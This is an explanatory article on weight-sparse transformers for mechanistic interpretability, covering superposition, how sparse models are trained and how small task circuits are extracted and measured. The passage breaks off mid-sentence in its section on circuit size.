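# Weight-sparse transformers: language models trained to contain small, traceable circuits

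## Why forcing most weights to zero might make a language model readable

A weight-sparse transformer is a language model in which nearly all of the weights are exactly zero. Weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training, and each one sets how strongly one unit of the network affects another. In a dense transformer, the kind behind today's large language models, almost no weights are zero, so each unit connects to thousands of others. Weight-sparse models are part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. If each unit keeps only a few connections, a person may be able to trace by hand how the model produces a particular behaviour.

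The central work is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), by six researchers at OpenAI, who posted it in November 2025 and presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They trained language models on Python code, the sparsest with about one weight in a thousand nonzero. They claimed that the parts of such a model that carry out a simple task are few enough to isolate and understand, and about 16 times fewer than in a dense model of similar predictive ability. Sparser weights made the models easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models softened this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the models interpretable. OpenAI released the weights of all the sparse models in the paper, the extracted circuits and code for displaying them. Anyone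 can download one of the models, with 0.4 billion parameters counting the zeros, as OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, or look through one neuron by neuron in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* on Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring the insides of models.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

A transformer language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Most later work follows the description of the transformer's parts in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

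An embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. At every position in the text, the model keeps a residual stream, which is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. One coordinate of the stream is called a residual channel. The layers come in pairs, an attention layer and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. Each layer reads its input from the stream through one set of weights and writes its output back through another. After the last layer, an unembedding converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The prediction error that remains on general text, the pretraining loss, is the usual measure of how capable such a model is.

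The MLP layers consist of neurons. A neuron multiplies each residual channel by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function that roughly keeps positive sums and suppresses negative ones. The output is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a second set of weights and adds the results to the residual channels. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every token.

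Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head computes three short vectors (a query, a key and a value) from the stream *x* at every position.

- q = W_Q x, k = W_K x, v = W_V x, where the W's are weight matrices.
- A_ij = softmax(q_i · k_j), the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*. The softmax function turns the raw products into positive shares that sum to one.
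- r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, the average of the values, weighted by those shares. A further matrix W_O carries r_i back into the stream at position *i*.

Queries and keys determine where an attention head takes information from, and values determine what it takes. Each coordinate of a query, key or value is called an attention channel. Without attention, the model could predict the next token only from the current one, for example by guessing "Obama" after "Barack".

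### Superposition

A network is easier to read if each neuron stands for one thing. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image classifier called InceptionV1 and found monosemantic neurons, which each respond to one thing, such as curves at a particular angle or dog heads. They also found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they could rule out a subtle feature common to all three. Polysemantic neurons make weights as well as activations hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. A single weight in a dense model can also take part in many different computations and contribute differently to each, which is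 the problem that motivates *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026).

The leading explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "is written in French") than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Only *n* directions in an *n*-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, because measuring one feature also picks up a little of the others. When features are rare, they seldom occur together, so the interference causes little error.

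Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

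*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through an example with two features and a single number. Each feature is independently 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, and only the difference h = f₁ − f₂ is stored. The positive part of h is the estimate of the first feature, and the positive part of −h is the estimate of the second. Both estimates are right unless the two features occur together, which happens with probability p². They then cancel, and both look absent. With p = 0.01, the expected squared error, summed over both features, is 2p² = 0.0002. Storing one feature perfectly and always guessing 0 for the other gives an error of 0.01, fifty times as large. Taking the positive part, a nonlinear step, matters because a purely linear reading of h recovers at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

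Networks can also compute with features stored this way. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Each neuron handled just one feature when features were common, but every neuron was highly polysemantic when each feature was present one time in a thousand. Even then, the network computed a useful approximation. They conjectured that practical networks noisily simulate much larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron and each neuron has only a few connections.

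Superposition is a conjecture based on tiny networks and synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues themselves said it was very unclear how far it generalises to real networks. Polysemantic neurons are also weaker evidence for it than they seem. Shi and colleagues note that two features stored in perpendicular directions, with no interference, will each show up in two neurons if those directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Researchers were still raising doubts about superposition in October 2026. Dense models are about as hard to interpret whether or not superposition is the cause, because their individual neurons and channels are poor units to reason with.

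### Circuits, and what is wrong with the ones in dense models

Olah and colleagues used the word circuit for a set of features and the weights connecting them, which together carry out a recognisable computation. In the image classifier, for example, they traced how simple curve detectors feed into better ones. Gao and colleagues define circuits in terms of much smaller parts. Their nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to a residual channel, and their edges are the nonzero weights between them.

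Researchers studying dense language models have mostly had to settle for coarser or less direct explanations. Conmy and colleagues (2023) built circuits from units as large as whole attention heads, which shows roughly where a computation happens but doesn't explain what happens inside each head. Cao and colleagues (2021) searched for fine-grained circuits in dense models, but Gao and colleagues judge the results too large to interpret directly.

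Most recent work on circuits uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the activations of the first, that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few of them. The directions often look like recognisable concepts, and researchers build circuits out of them instead of neurons. Gao and colleagues object to the size of these circuits, noting that Marks and colleagues (2025) needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a behaviour. Gao and colleagues also object that the circuits may partly reflect the dictionary, which comes from a separate training process and hides complicated computations that nobody fully understands. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) got cleaner results with a related tool that imitates what the MLP layers compute, on production models far larger than any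 weight-sparse one. Even there, according to Gao and colleagues, the method does not fully explain where attention heads attend, and the general connections between features are so noisy that the analyst has to build a new graph for each prompt.

Gao and colleagues are describing methods that compete with their own, but the worry about dictionaries has independent support. In their survey, Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. They also find that the recovered features are useful for detection and intervention in particular settings.

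### Three kinds of sparsity

A sparse autoencoder makes activations sparse, so only a few dictionary entries are nonzero on any one input, and which ones are nonzero varies by input. It doesn't limit how many other entries an active entry can influence. Weight sparsity limits the connections within the model, because a weight of zero removes a connection for every input.

Gao and colleagues make both weights and activations sparse. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The limit on activations is milder. At each node location, the model keeps the quarter of activations with the largest magnitude and sets the rest to zero. They found that a little activation sparsity helps, but too much worsens the balance between capability and interpretability. Sparser weights also made the activations in the residual stream sparser, though no rule required this, which is some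 reason to think that restricting weights is the more basic of the two.

Mixture-of-experts models, common among large language models, are sparse in yet another way. They divide their neurons into blocks, called experts, and run only a few blocks on each token, which saves computation. Nearly all the weights inside each block are nonzero, so Gao and colleagues count these models as weight-dense. But Elhage and colleagues expected them to have less superposition than other models, because a model that doesn't run all its neurons on each token can have more of them for the same amount of computation.

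### The argument for sparse weights

Elhage and colleagues listed three ways to deal with superposition: train models that lack it, find the overlapping directions afterwards (the autoencoder approach), or combine the two. They easily removed it from their toy networks with a penalty on activations, but expected that doing the same in a real language model would greatly reduce its performance. They thought a model without superposition would be a powerful research tool even if it performed badly. Gao and colleagues took up the idea of changing the model itself, but restricted the weights instead of the activations. Engineers had already studied sparse training for years, and Wong and colleagues (2021) had given a network a sparse final layer to make it easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues applied the restriction to every weight matrix of a language model, including the token embeddings.

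The paper's argument starts with the residual stream. In a dense transformer, rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to it gives a model that behaves identically. No individual channel is special, so there is no reason for any one to mean anything. Rotating a matrix that is mostly zeros generally fills in the zeros, so limiting the number of nonzero weights removes this freedom and makes the individual channels special.

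Limiting the number of nonzero weights also pushes training toward keeping each concept on few channels. Suppose three neurons write a concept into the residual stream and five others read it. This takes eight weights if the concept sits on one channel and eighty if it is spread over ten. A dense model has those weights anyway, but a sparse model would have seventy-two fewer connections to use elsewhere. The limit also favors using few neurons, since every extra neuron needs its own connections in and out.

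The argument also depends on width. Superposition is useful when a model has too few dimensions to give each concept its own. Gao and colleagues limit the total number of nonzero weights, so they can widen a model by adding neurons and channels while keeping that number the same. The wider model has more room to represent concepts separately, even though its connections are scarce, so there is less to gain from making unrelated concepts share a neuron.

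None of this guarantees a readable model. The limit on nonzero weights discourages spreading one concept over many channels, but it does much less to discourage putting two concepts on one channel. The pair of opposite features in the example above needs only one weight per feature to store. Interference and the availability of spare channels discourage this kind of sharing, but only experiments can show whether they are enough. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a post for general readers, describes the idea as the project's "central research bet".

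If sparse weights make a model more readable, then at equal pretraining loss a sparse model should need fewer nodes and edges for a given task than a dense one, and a person inspecting those nodes should be able to say what they do. Critics have also raised the harder question of whether a small circuit extracted from a sparse model shows what the whole model computes, for example in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Gao and colleagues report that concepts are still spread across several nodes that also do other jobs, especially in more complex tasks, though much less than in dense models. They suspect that wider models might fix this, but say that a small amount of superposition may help any model, in which case sparse weights alone would not remove it.

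## How a weight-sparse transformer is trained

Training a weight-sparse transformer works much like training an ordinary one, except that after every update the training program sets most of the weights back to zero. Gao and colleagues make the model sparse gradually, raising the learning rate as they do so, and change several parts of the standard transformer so that zero has the same meaning throughout the network. They ran their experiments at different times, with slightly different settings.

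### One training step

A language model learns by gradient descent. The program runs the model on a batch of text and measures the cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It then computes the gradient, the rate at which the cross-entropy changes with each weight. An optimizer uses the gradient to move each weight a little in the direction that reduces the cross-entropy.

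Training uses AdamW, a common optimizer that stores two running averages for each weight, known as moments. The moment m averages the recent gradients, and v averages their squares. For a weight matrix W and a learning rate η, one step goes as follows, leaving out a correction to m and v that matters only early in training.

1. Compute the gradient G for every entry of W, including the entries that are currently zero.
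2. If the root-mean-square of the gradient is above 1, scale the gradient down until it equals 1.
3. Update the moments: m ← 0.9m + 0.1G and v ← 0.95v + 0.05G².
4. Update the weights: W ← W − η(m / (√v + 0.1) + 0.1W). The last term, weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly.
5. Keep the k entries of W with the largest magnitude and set all the others to exactly zero.

The first four steps are ordinary training, and the top-k selection in step 5 makes the model sparse. The program applies this selection to each matrix separately and keeps the same fraction of entries in each. The selection also covers the biases, which are constants that the network adds to its sums.

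In a made-up example, a matrix has four weights, A, B, C and D, and only two may be nonzero after each training step. They start the step at 0.50, −0.30, 0 and 0. The optimizer changes them by −0.02, +0.10, −0.25 and +0.05, which gives 0.48, −0.20, −0.25 and 0.05. The program keeps the two weights with the largest magnitudes, A and C, and sets B and D to zero, so connection C replaces connection B. The model's connections can therefore change at every step, and training has to find good connections as well as good values for them.

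### Why the gradients stay dense

C could return because the gradient exists for zero weights too. For a weight that connects residual channel j to neuron i, the gradient is

G_ij = Σ_t δ_i(t) x_j(t),

where x_j(t) is the activation of the channel at token t, and δ_i(t) is how fast the error changes with the neuron's input sum at that token. The weight W_ij is not a factor in this formula. If the channel tends to be active when a change in the neuron's input would help, the gradient is large, even if no connection exists yet.

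Only k entries of the update end up mattering, but the program has to compute all of them to find out which, because it selects the largest entries of the updated matrix. The moments raise the same difficulty. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues tried to store only the most important moments, up to some multiple of the number of nonzero weights, but this made training noticeably worse at every reasonable multiple. They therefore kept the gradients and both moments dense, as in a standard implementation, which is one reason sparse models are slow to train.

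A zeroed weight can return only if a single update moves it past the smallest weight that the matrix is keeping, because step 5 sets it back to zero whenever it falls short. Step 5 doesn't reset the moments, though, so if the gradient points the same way for several steps, m builds up and the next update is larger.

The constant 0.1 in the denominator of step 4 makes weights with large gradients much more likely to come back than weights with small ones. AdamW normally uses a tiny constant, about 10⁻⁸, so a weight with a steady gradient moves by about η per step whether that gradient is large or small. With 0.1, a steady gradient of 1 produces a step of 0.91η, but a steady gradient of 0.01 produces only 0.09η. Gao and colleagues give no reason for choosing 0.1, though they compared it with other values from 0.001 to 1.

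### How many connections a neuron keeps

In a model with 2,048 residual channels and 8,192 neurons per MLP layer, the matrix through which an MLP layer reads from the residual stream has 16,777,216 entries. If the model keeps 1 weight in 256, 65,536 of them are nonzero. Each neuron then reads from an average of 8 residual channels, instead of all 2,048 as in a dense model, and each channel feeds an average of 32 neurons. The token embeddings are equally sparse, so each token's embedding would write to about 8 channels.

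In the sparsest models, where 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a matrix of the same size has about 16,800 nonzero weights, or two per neuron. The selection depends only on magnitude, so these weights won't be spread evenly across neurons, and some neurons can lose all of theirs.

A neuron that has lost all its connections cannot recover, so its place in the matrix is wasted. The gradient of its incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weights, which are zero. The gradient of its outgoing weights is proportional to its activation, which is also zero unless the neuron has a bias.

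To reduce the number of dead neurons, Gao and colleagues don't zero a weight if doing so would leave a neuron or attention channel with fewer than four nonzero values. They are not convinced that this minimum is a good idea, because it increases the pretraining loss and its effect on interpretability is unclear, and they may not use it in future models. They also suspect that it keeps some unneeded neurons alive, which could make randomly chosen neurons look less monosemantic. Training still leaves many dead neurons, and they hope that better ways of restarting neurons will fix this.

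The floor of four weights per neuron is also hard to reconcile with the sparsest settings. If it applies to each matrix separately, 8,192 neurons need 32,768 weights, about twice the number allowed in the example at a density of 1 in 1,000. At that density, either the matrices must be wider or the four must include both incoming and outgoing weights. Gao and colleagues do not specify which.

### The schedule

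Every matrix is dense at the start of training, and k then decreases linearly until it reaches its target halfway through. In the example matrix, about half the entries would still be nonzero after a quarter of training, and 65,536 would remain at the halfway point. During the second half, k stays at its target, though which weights are nonzero can still change. For the largest and sparsest models, Gao and colleagues found it better to spread the decrease over the first 80% of training.

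Starting dense plausibly helps because every possible connection has some time to become useful before the selection gets strict. Gao and colleagues found that this gradual decline, which they call annealing, helps optimization substantially. But they also tried schedules that drop to the target over the first few training steps, and these reached a similar final loss, so it is less clear that the decline needs to be slow. This matters for larger models, because a long dense phase would take a huge amount of compute.

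The learning rate has to rise as the number of nonzero weights, L0, falls. Gao and colleagues take an ordinary schedule, which warms up and then decays, and multiply it by 1/√L0. Keeping 1 weight in 256 therefore makes the learning rate √256 = 16 times as high as a dense model's at the same point in the schedule. Keeping 1 in 1,000 makes it about 32 times as high.

They present this rule as an empirical finding, but a simple argument gives the same square root. A neuron adds up its inputs multiplied by their weights. If it has n independent inputs with weights of typical size w, the sum has a typical size proportional to w√n. Cutting n by a factor of 256 therefore requires weights 16 times as large to keep the sum the same size. The steps that adjust the weights should then be larger by about the same factor.

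Most of this increase comes at the end of annealing. In the example, the factor is 1.4 when the decline is half complete, 3.1 when it is 90% complete, and 16 at the end. Meanwhile, the ordinary part of the schedule decays, so the learning rate rises to a sharp peak and then falls, a shape Gao and colleagues call a sharkfin. Without the 1/√L0 factor, annealing had no benefit.

High learning rates make training unstable, and two standard precautions, gradient clipping and warmup, were very important. Gao and colleagues call gradient clipping, the rescaling in step 2, essential for stability. Warmup raises the learning rate from near zero at the start of training, over the first 1% of training in most of their experiments. Removing it substantially worsened the best achievable loss, and lengthening it to 5% or 10% slightly improved the loss.

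Because of a bug, the embeddings, unembeddings and biases in the released models did not follow the annealing schedule. They went from dense to sparse within a fairly small number of steps in the middle of training. Gao and colleagues kept the bug because fixing it made the models very slightly worse in both capability and interpretability. This is more evidence that the exact shape of the annealing is not critical, at least for these smaller parts of the model.

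Training on more tokens lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits for individual tasks larger, so the trade-off between loss and circuit size did not improve.

For most of these comparisons, Gao and colleagues trained narrower models, with 256 to 1,024 residual channels, at a range of learning rates. The charts show pretraining loss, so a setting that was neutral in these tests was neutral for capability but could still greatly affect how readable the model is.

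### The architecture

Weight-sparse transformers start from the design of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Most of the experiments use 8 pairs of attention and MLP layers, a residual stream of 2,048 channels and texts of up to 256 tokens. Some of the best-known results come from other configurations. According to *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, OpenAI's guide to the released code, the model that closes Python strings has 118 million parameters including zeros, and OpenAI trained it with an older method that used several levels of L0 at once. Its string-closing circuit uses attention layer 10, counting from zero, so the model has at least 11 layers. The model that counts nested brackets has 475 million parameters.

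**Normalization.** Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, so that its overall size stays steady. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average over all channels. A channel at exactly zero would then come out nonzero whenever the average was not zero. Gao and colleagues use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction:

RMSNorm(x)_j = g_j x_j / √(mean of x²),

where g_j is a learned scale for channel j. A channel at zero stays at zero, so zero can mean that a concept is absent. The scales also don't add any connections. Multiplying every weight that reads channel j by g_j has the same effect as the scale itself, and a zero weight multiplied by g_j is still zero. The program can therefore fold the scales into the other weights without changing L0.

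**Activation sparsity.** An operation called AbsTopK keeps the activations with the largest magnitudes, positive or negative, usually a quarter of them, and sets the rest to zero. It acts on what a layer reads from the residual stream, on the queries, keys and values separately, on the neurons, and on what the layer writes back. A layer reading from 2,048 channels would receive at most 512 nonzero values at each token. The residual stream itself is rarely exactly zero because it is a sum of many sparse outputs.

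Each attention head has only 16 channels for its queries, keys and values. In the usual GPT-2 arrangement, where the head sizes add up to the model's width, a layer of width 2,048 has 128 heads. The value channels in a head share one attention pattern, so many small heads make it easier for unrelated computations to use separate patterns. Gao and colleagues report anecdotally that small heads seem more monosemantic, but small heads make the computation less efficient.

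**Attention sinks.** Because attention shares sum to one, a standard head has to attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant. Some of the models add a learned constant b for each head to the denominator:

A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / (exp(b) + Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l)).

If every product q · k is well below b, all the shares are close to zero and the head moves almost no information. If one product is well above b, the head attends to that token as usual. The constant thus acts as a threshold, which the bracket-counting model uses and the string-closing model lacks. Gao and colleagues found that sinks give cleaner attention circuits and have little effect on the loss.

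Gao and colleagues add a bigram table, with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary, so that the sparse weights don't have to memorize which tokens tend to follow which. The model looks up the row for the current token and adds it to its final scores for the next token, which lowers the loss. The table is dense, but each entry is easy to interpret because it raises or lowers the score for one specific token following another.

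The table is a sizable exception to sparsity. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it has 4.2 million entries, while the models' other nonzero weights number at most in the tens of millions. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would require 2.5 billion entries. In later work, Drori (2026) went further by attaching a dense output head to a sparse core. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, this design balances loss and sparsity better than a fully sparse model does.

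**Positions.** Unlike most transformers, most of the weight-sparse models are given no information about each token's position in the text. Leaving it out was roughly neutral for the loss. The models can still learn something about order because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. Haviv and colleagues (2022) had found that transformers without explicit positional information still learn some of it. In some earlier experiments, Gao and colleagues put learned position vectors in separate channels that the layers could read but not write to. This made the attention heads' activations sparser and easier to interpret, so the models without positional information are not the most interpretable version they tried.

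The models also use separate embedding and unembedding matrices, whereas many language models use one matrix for both. Each token has very few connections in a sparse matrix, and separate matrices let it use different channels as an input and as an output.

### The training data

Two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base, wrote the Python training data for the sparse models. One part has 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple code that repeats common patterns, and the other has 25 billion tokens meant to resemble Python code in general. Some of the smaller experiments used only the simple part.

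The idea of training on simple code came from *TinyStories*, in which Eldan and Li (2023) showed that very small models can write coherent English if they learn from simple enough stories. Gao and colleagues hoped that simple code would likewise lead small models to form interesting circuits, without reducing the data to a toy. They did not test whether simple code has this effect. The comparison with dense models is still fair because those models learned from the same data, but some of the circuits' simplicity could come from the simplicity of the code.

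Byte-pair encoding splits the code into tokens. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pairs that occur together most often, stopping at a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. Such a small vocabulary suits code, where a few keywords and symbols appear constantly, and it keeps the embeddings and the bigram table small.

Drori applied the method to English text rather than Python, training a sparse model on SimpleStories, a collection of simple stories. About 98% of the model's weights are zero. Drori also trained a dense model of the same design for comparison.

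### Earlier methods of sparse training

Most parts of this training method are older than the idea of using it for interpretability. Engineers had already developed several ways to choose the nonzero weights during training, because sparse networks could use less memory and computation.

The annealing schedule comes from gradual magnitude pruning, which Zhu and Gupta (2017) described in *To Prune, or Not to Prune*. That method starts with a dense network and removes more of the smallest weights as training goes on. The full training method is close to RigL, which Evci and colleagues (2021) presented in *Rigging the Lottery*. Gao and colleagues say that RigL differs slightly in how it chooses which weights to drop. They also mention that spreading the selection over many steps, as RigL does, might avoid the need to compute a full dense gradient every time.

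Top-KAST, by Jayakumar and colleagues (2021), keeps all the weights in CPU memory and uses only the largest ones in the network. A weight outside the selection therefore keeps its value, whereas in the method of Gao and colleagues it restarts from zero at every step and only its moments carry over.

Another approach is to make the number of nonzero weights part of the training objective. The obvious way is to minimize

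error + λ · L0,

where λ sets the price of each nonzero weight. The difficulty is that L0 is a count. It stays constant when a weight changes from 0.3 to 0.2 and jumps only when the weight reaches exactly zero, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the optimizer nothing to follow. Louizos and colleagues (2018) replaced the count with a smooth estimate of it, which they built from a probability distribution called HardConcrete.

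Gao and colleagues compared this penalty with top-k selection on a toy language modelling task, after making two changes to help the penalty. They started a fixed share of the parameters at zero, whereas Louizos and colleagues had started them all at roughly the same value. They also stopped applying the penalty once sparsity reached a set level, because the model often switched off all its weights and could then learn nothing more.

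Even with these changes, the penalty gave a slightly higher loss than top-k at every level of sparsity. Gao and colleagues note that this agrees with the findings of Gale and colleagues (2019), who compared such techniques on machine translation. The gap was small and measured on a toy task, so the result doesn't rule out smooth penalties for larger models. Top-k is also more practical because it fixes the number of nonzero weights in advance. With a penalty, that number depends on λ, so comparing models of equal sparsity requires finding the right λ by trial.

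## How the circuit for one task is extracted and counted

Even the sparsest models have hundreds of thousands of nonzero weights, too many to read one by one. To find the weights behind a single behaviour, Gao and colleagues choose a narrow task, freeze as much of the trained model as they can without ruining its performance on that task, and count the connections in what remains. The count depends on the tasks, what qualifies as a part of the model, and how well the search for parts to freeze works.

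### The tasks

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks by hand, all about Python. In each task, the model reads some code and has to predict which of two tokens comes next. The prompts come in pairs with opposite answers. In the quote task, for example, the two prompts differ only in the opening quotation mark. These are simplified versions of four of the tasks:

| Task | First prompt | Next token | Second prompt | Next token |
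|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | `print("Circuits` | `")` | `print('Circuits` | `')` |
| Counting brackets | `values = [5, 3, 11` | `]` | `values = [[5, 3, 11` | `]]` |
| Tracking a variable's type | `current = set()` … `current` | `.add` | `current = ""` … `current` | `+=` |
| Ending a line | `while True` | `:` | `return True` | newline |

In the third task, several lines of unrelated code separate the assignment from the later use of `current`. A harder version gives the variable a different name in each pair. Other tasks include choosing `enumerate` or `range` depending on how many variables a loop has, completing the swap `x, y = y, x`, and deciding from a file's name whether the code will open it for reading or writing.

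The tokenizer affected the design of the tasks. Gao and colleagues used `("` and `('` in the quote task because each is always a single token, whereas a quotation mark alone can end up in various tokens. In the bracket task, `],` is also a single token, so a bare `]` is unlikely to mean that one row of a nested list has ended and another will follow.

The task loss is the cross-entropy on the correct token, averaged over the prompts. Unless they say otherwise, Gao and colleagues look for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15. This means a probability of about 0.86 for the correct token, since e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86, while an even split between the two answers would give a loss of 0.69. Because the loss is an average, a circuit can meet the target and still get some prompts wrong. For example, it could give the correct token a probability of 0.95 on 19 prompts out of 20 and only 0.13 on the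 last one.

### Nodes and edges

Each node corresponds to a row or a column of a weight matrix. There are four kinds:

- a residual channel as one layer reads it, after normalization
- a neuron, after its nonlinear function
- a query, key or value channel in an attention head
- a residual channel as one layer writes to it, just before the output joins the stream

A residual channel therefore counts as a separate node each time a layer reads it or writes to it. In a model with 8 pairs of layers, 2,048 residual channels, 8,192 neurons per MLP layer and attention channels that match the residual stream's width, the total is about 180,000 nodes.

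An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The smallest possible MLP circuit is one neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to one. It has three nodes (the read, the neuron and the write) and two edges (the weight into the neuron and the weight out of it). A second input channel would add one node and one edge.

Other links within a circuit don't count as edges because they involve no learned weight. If one neuron writes to a channel and a neuron in a later layer reads that channel, the residual stream carries the value between them without adding an edge. Multiplying queries by keys doesn't add edges either. A circuit can therefore have more nodes than edges.

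### Learning which nodes to keep

Nobody can try all the subsets of 180,000 nodes, so Gao and colleagues use gradient descent to search for a good one. The model's weights stay fixed, and the search adjusts one number τ_i for each node i. This number determines a mask, which is 1 if the node belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't:

- m_i = 1 if τ_i > 0, and 0 otherwise
- x̃_i = m_i x_i + (1 − m_i) x̄_i

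Here x_i is the node's normal activation, x̄_i is its average activation over the pretraining text, and x̃_i is the value that the rest of the model receives. A node outside the circuit is fixed at its average value (mean ablation), so it carries no information about the particular prompt.

The mask is the same for every prompt and every token position. A neuron needed only at the opening quote therefore stays in the circuit at all the other tokens too. The same circuit also has to produce both answers. For these reasons, Gao and colleagues describe their circuits as global, in contrast to methods that build a new explanation for each prompt.

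The search minimizes

task loss + λk,

where k is the number of nodes in the circuit and λ is the price of each one. With the price at which tuning starts, λ = 0.0001, a thousand nodes add 0.1 to the objective.

The mask is a step function of τ_i, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, the same problem that a penalty on L0 has. Gao and colleagues keep the step when they run the model, but when they compute gradients they replace its slope with that of a smooth S-shaped curve, the sigmoid. The result is called a surrogate gradient, and it is deliberately inexact. For node i it comes to

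s′(τ_i) · (g_i + λ), with g_i = Σ (∂L/∂x̃_i)(x_i − x̄_i),

where L is the task loss, s′ is the slope of the sigmoid, and the sum runs over prompts and tokens. The term g_i estimates how the task loss changes if the node's real activations replace its average. If they would lower the loss by more than λ, then τ_i tends to rise, and otherwise it tends to fall.

Nodes outside the circuit also get a gradient, so the search can add them back. The sigmoid's temperature sets how gradual the curve is, and therefore how strongly the search can still move a node that is far from the threshold. At the initial temperature of 1, the slope is 0.25 at τ = 0 and still about 0.20 at τ = 1 or −1, the limits that Gao and colleagues set for τ, so the search can adjust all the nodes at similar rates.

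The full procedure goes as follows.

1. Start each τ_i near 0.1, with a little random noise, so that almost every node is in the circuit.
2. Run 64 pairs of prompts, 128 sequences in all, through the masked model, and compute the task loss and the surrogate gradient.
3. Update every τ_i with AdamW, clip it to the range from −1 to 1, and repeat with a learning rate that declines linearly.

A simpler method, attribution-based pruning, scores every node once by using gradients to estimate its effect on the task loss, then keeps the highest-scoring nodes. Gao and colleagues found that their learned masks produced much smaller circuits than this method at every target loss. They do not explain the gap in detail, but one likely reason is that nodes can substitute for each other. If two nodes do the same job, removing either one may do little harm, so both can get low scores even though the task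 needs one of them. The learned method recomputes its gradients as the circuit shrinks, so once one node is gone, the other can become more important.

Cao and colleagues (2021) had already learned fine-grained masks by gradient descent, using a smooth approximation instead of a hard step. Gao and colleagues also tried pruning with the HardConcrete distribution, but it did not outperform their own method.

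### From a learned mask to a finished circuit

Training the masks rarely produces a circuit with a task loss of exactly 0.15, so Gao and colleagues then use bisection to find the number of nodes that just meets the target. If a circuit with 200 nodes has too high a loss and one with 400 has a lower loss than necessary, they try 300, and continue halving the gap. The final number sometimes differs substantially from the number from training.

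Gao and colleagues then correct the pruned model's output. The model may rank the right token above the wrong one but give it too little probability, because many of the nodes that made the full model confident are now frozen. To correct this, they fit a scale and a shift to the final scores, or logits, using 16 steps of L-BFGS, a standard optimizer. For example, if the correct token scores 0.5 higher than the alternative, its probability in a choice between the two is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. Multiplying the scores by four raises the probability to 0.88 and lowers the loss to 0.13, which meets the target without adding any nodes.

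Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this rescaling is principled in general. It corrects the circuit's confidence, which the two-way tasks are not mainly meant to test, but the scale and shift are not part of the original model. A circuit that meets the target only after rescaling can distinguish the two cases without reproducing how strongly the full model favours one answer.

The normalization layers can have a similar effect even without a fitted scale. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication on English text, Drori found that pruning makes the residual stream smaller, so the final normalization multiplies what remains by a larger factor. A few nodes that each push slightly toward the right answer can then have a large effect. When Drori fixed the normalization factors at their values in the full model, the circuits had to be much larger to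 reach the same task loss.

Circuit size also depends on the value given to frozen nodes. Drori usually found much smaller circuits by setting nodes to zero rather than to their averages, and used zero for the rest of the replication. Drori later wrote that averages might have given circuits that matched the original model more closely, but with about 100 nodes even for the simple task of matching a pronoun to a name. Circuit sizes can therefore be compared only between studies that freeze nodes in the same way.

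The search also has many settings, including the penalty λ, the learning rate, the temperature and the initial values of τ. No one combination works for every case, so Gao and colleagues tune the settings separately for each pair of model and task. They use CARBS, an automatic tuning method by Fetterman and colleagues (2023), in 32 rounds of 8 parallel runs. That makes 256 pruning runs for one task and 5,120 for all 20 tasks in one model. The first rounds generally give poor circuits, and the circuits get much better towards the end.

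The search can miss the smallest circuit, so the size it reports is only an upper limit on that circuit's size. The result also depends partly on chance. Drori ran the search 100 times on one model and task with the best settings, changing only the random starting masks and the order of the data, and only 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15.

### Circuit size as a measure of interpretability

The main measure of interpretability in the paper is the geometric mean of the number of edges over the 20 tasks. If E_1 to E_20 are the edge counts, it equals

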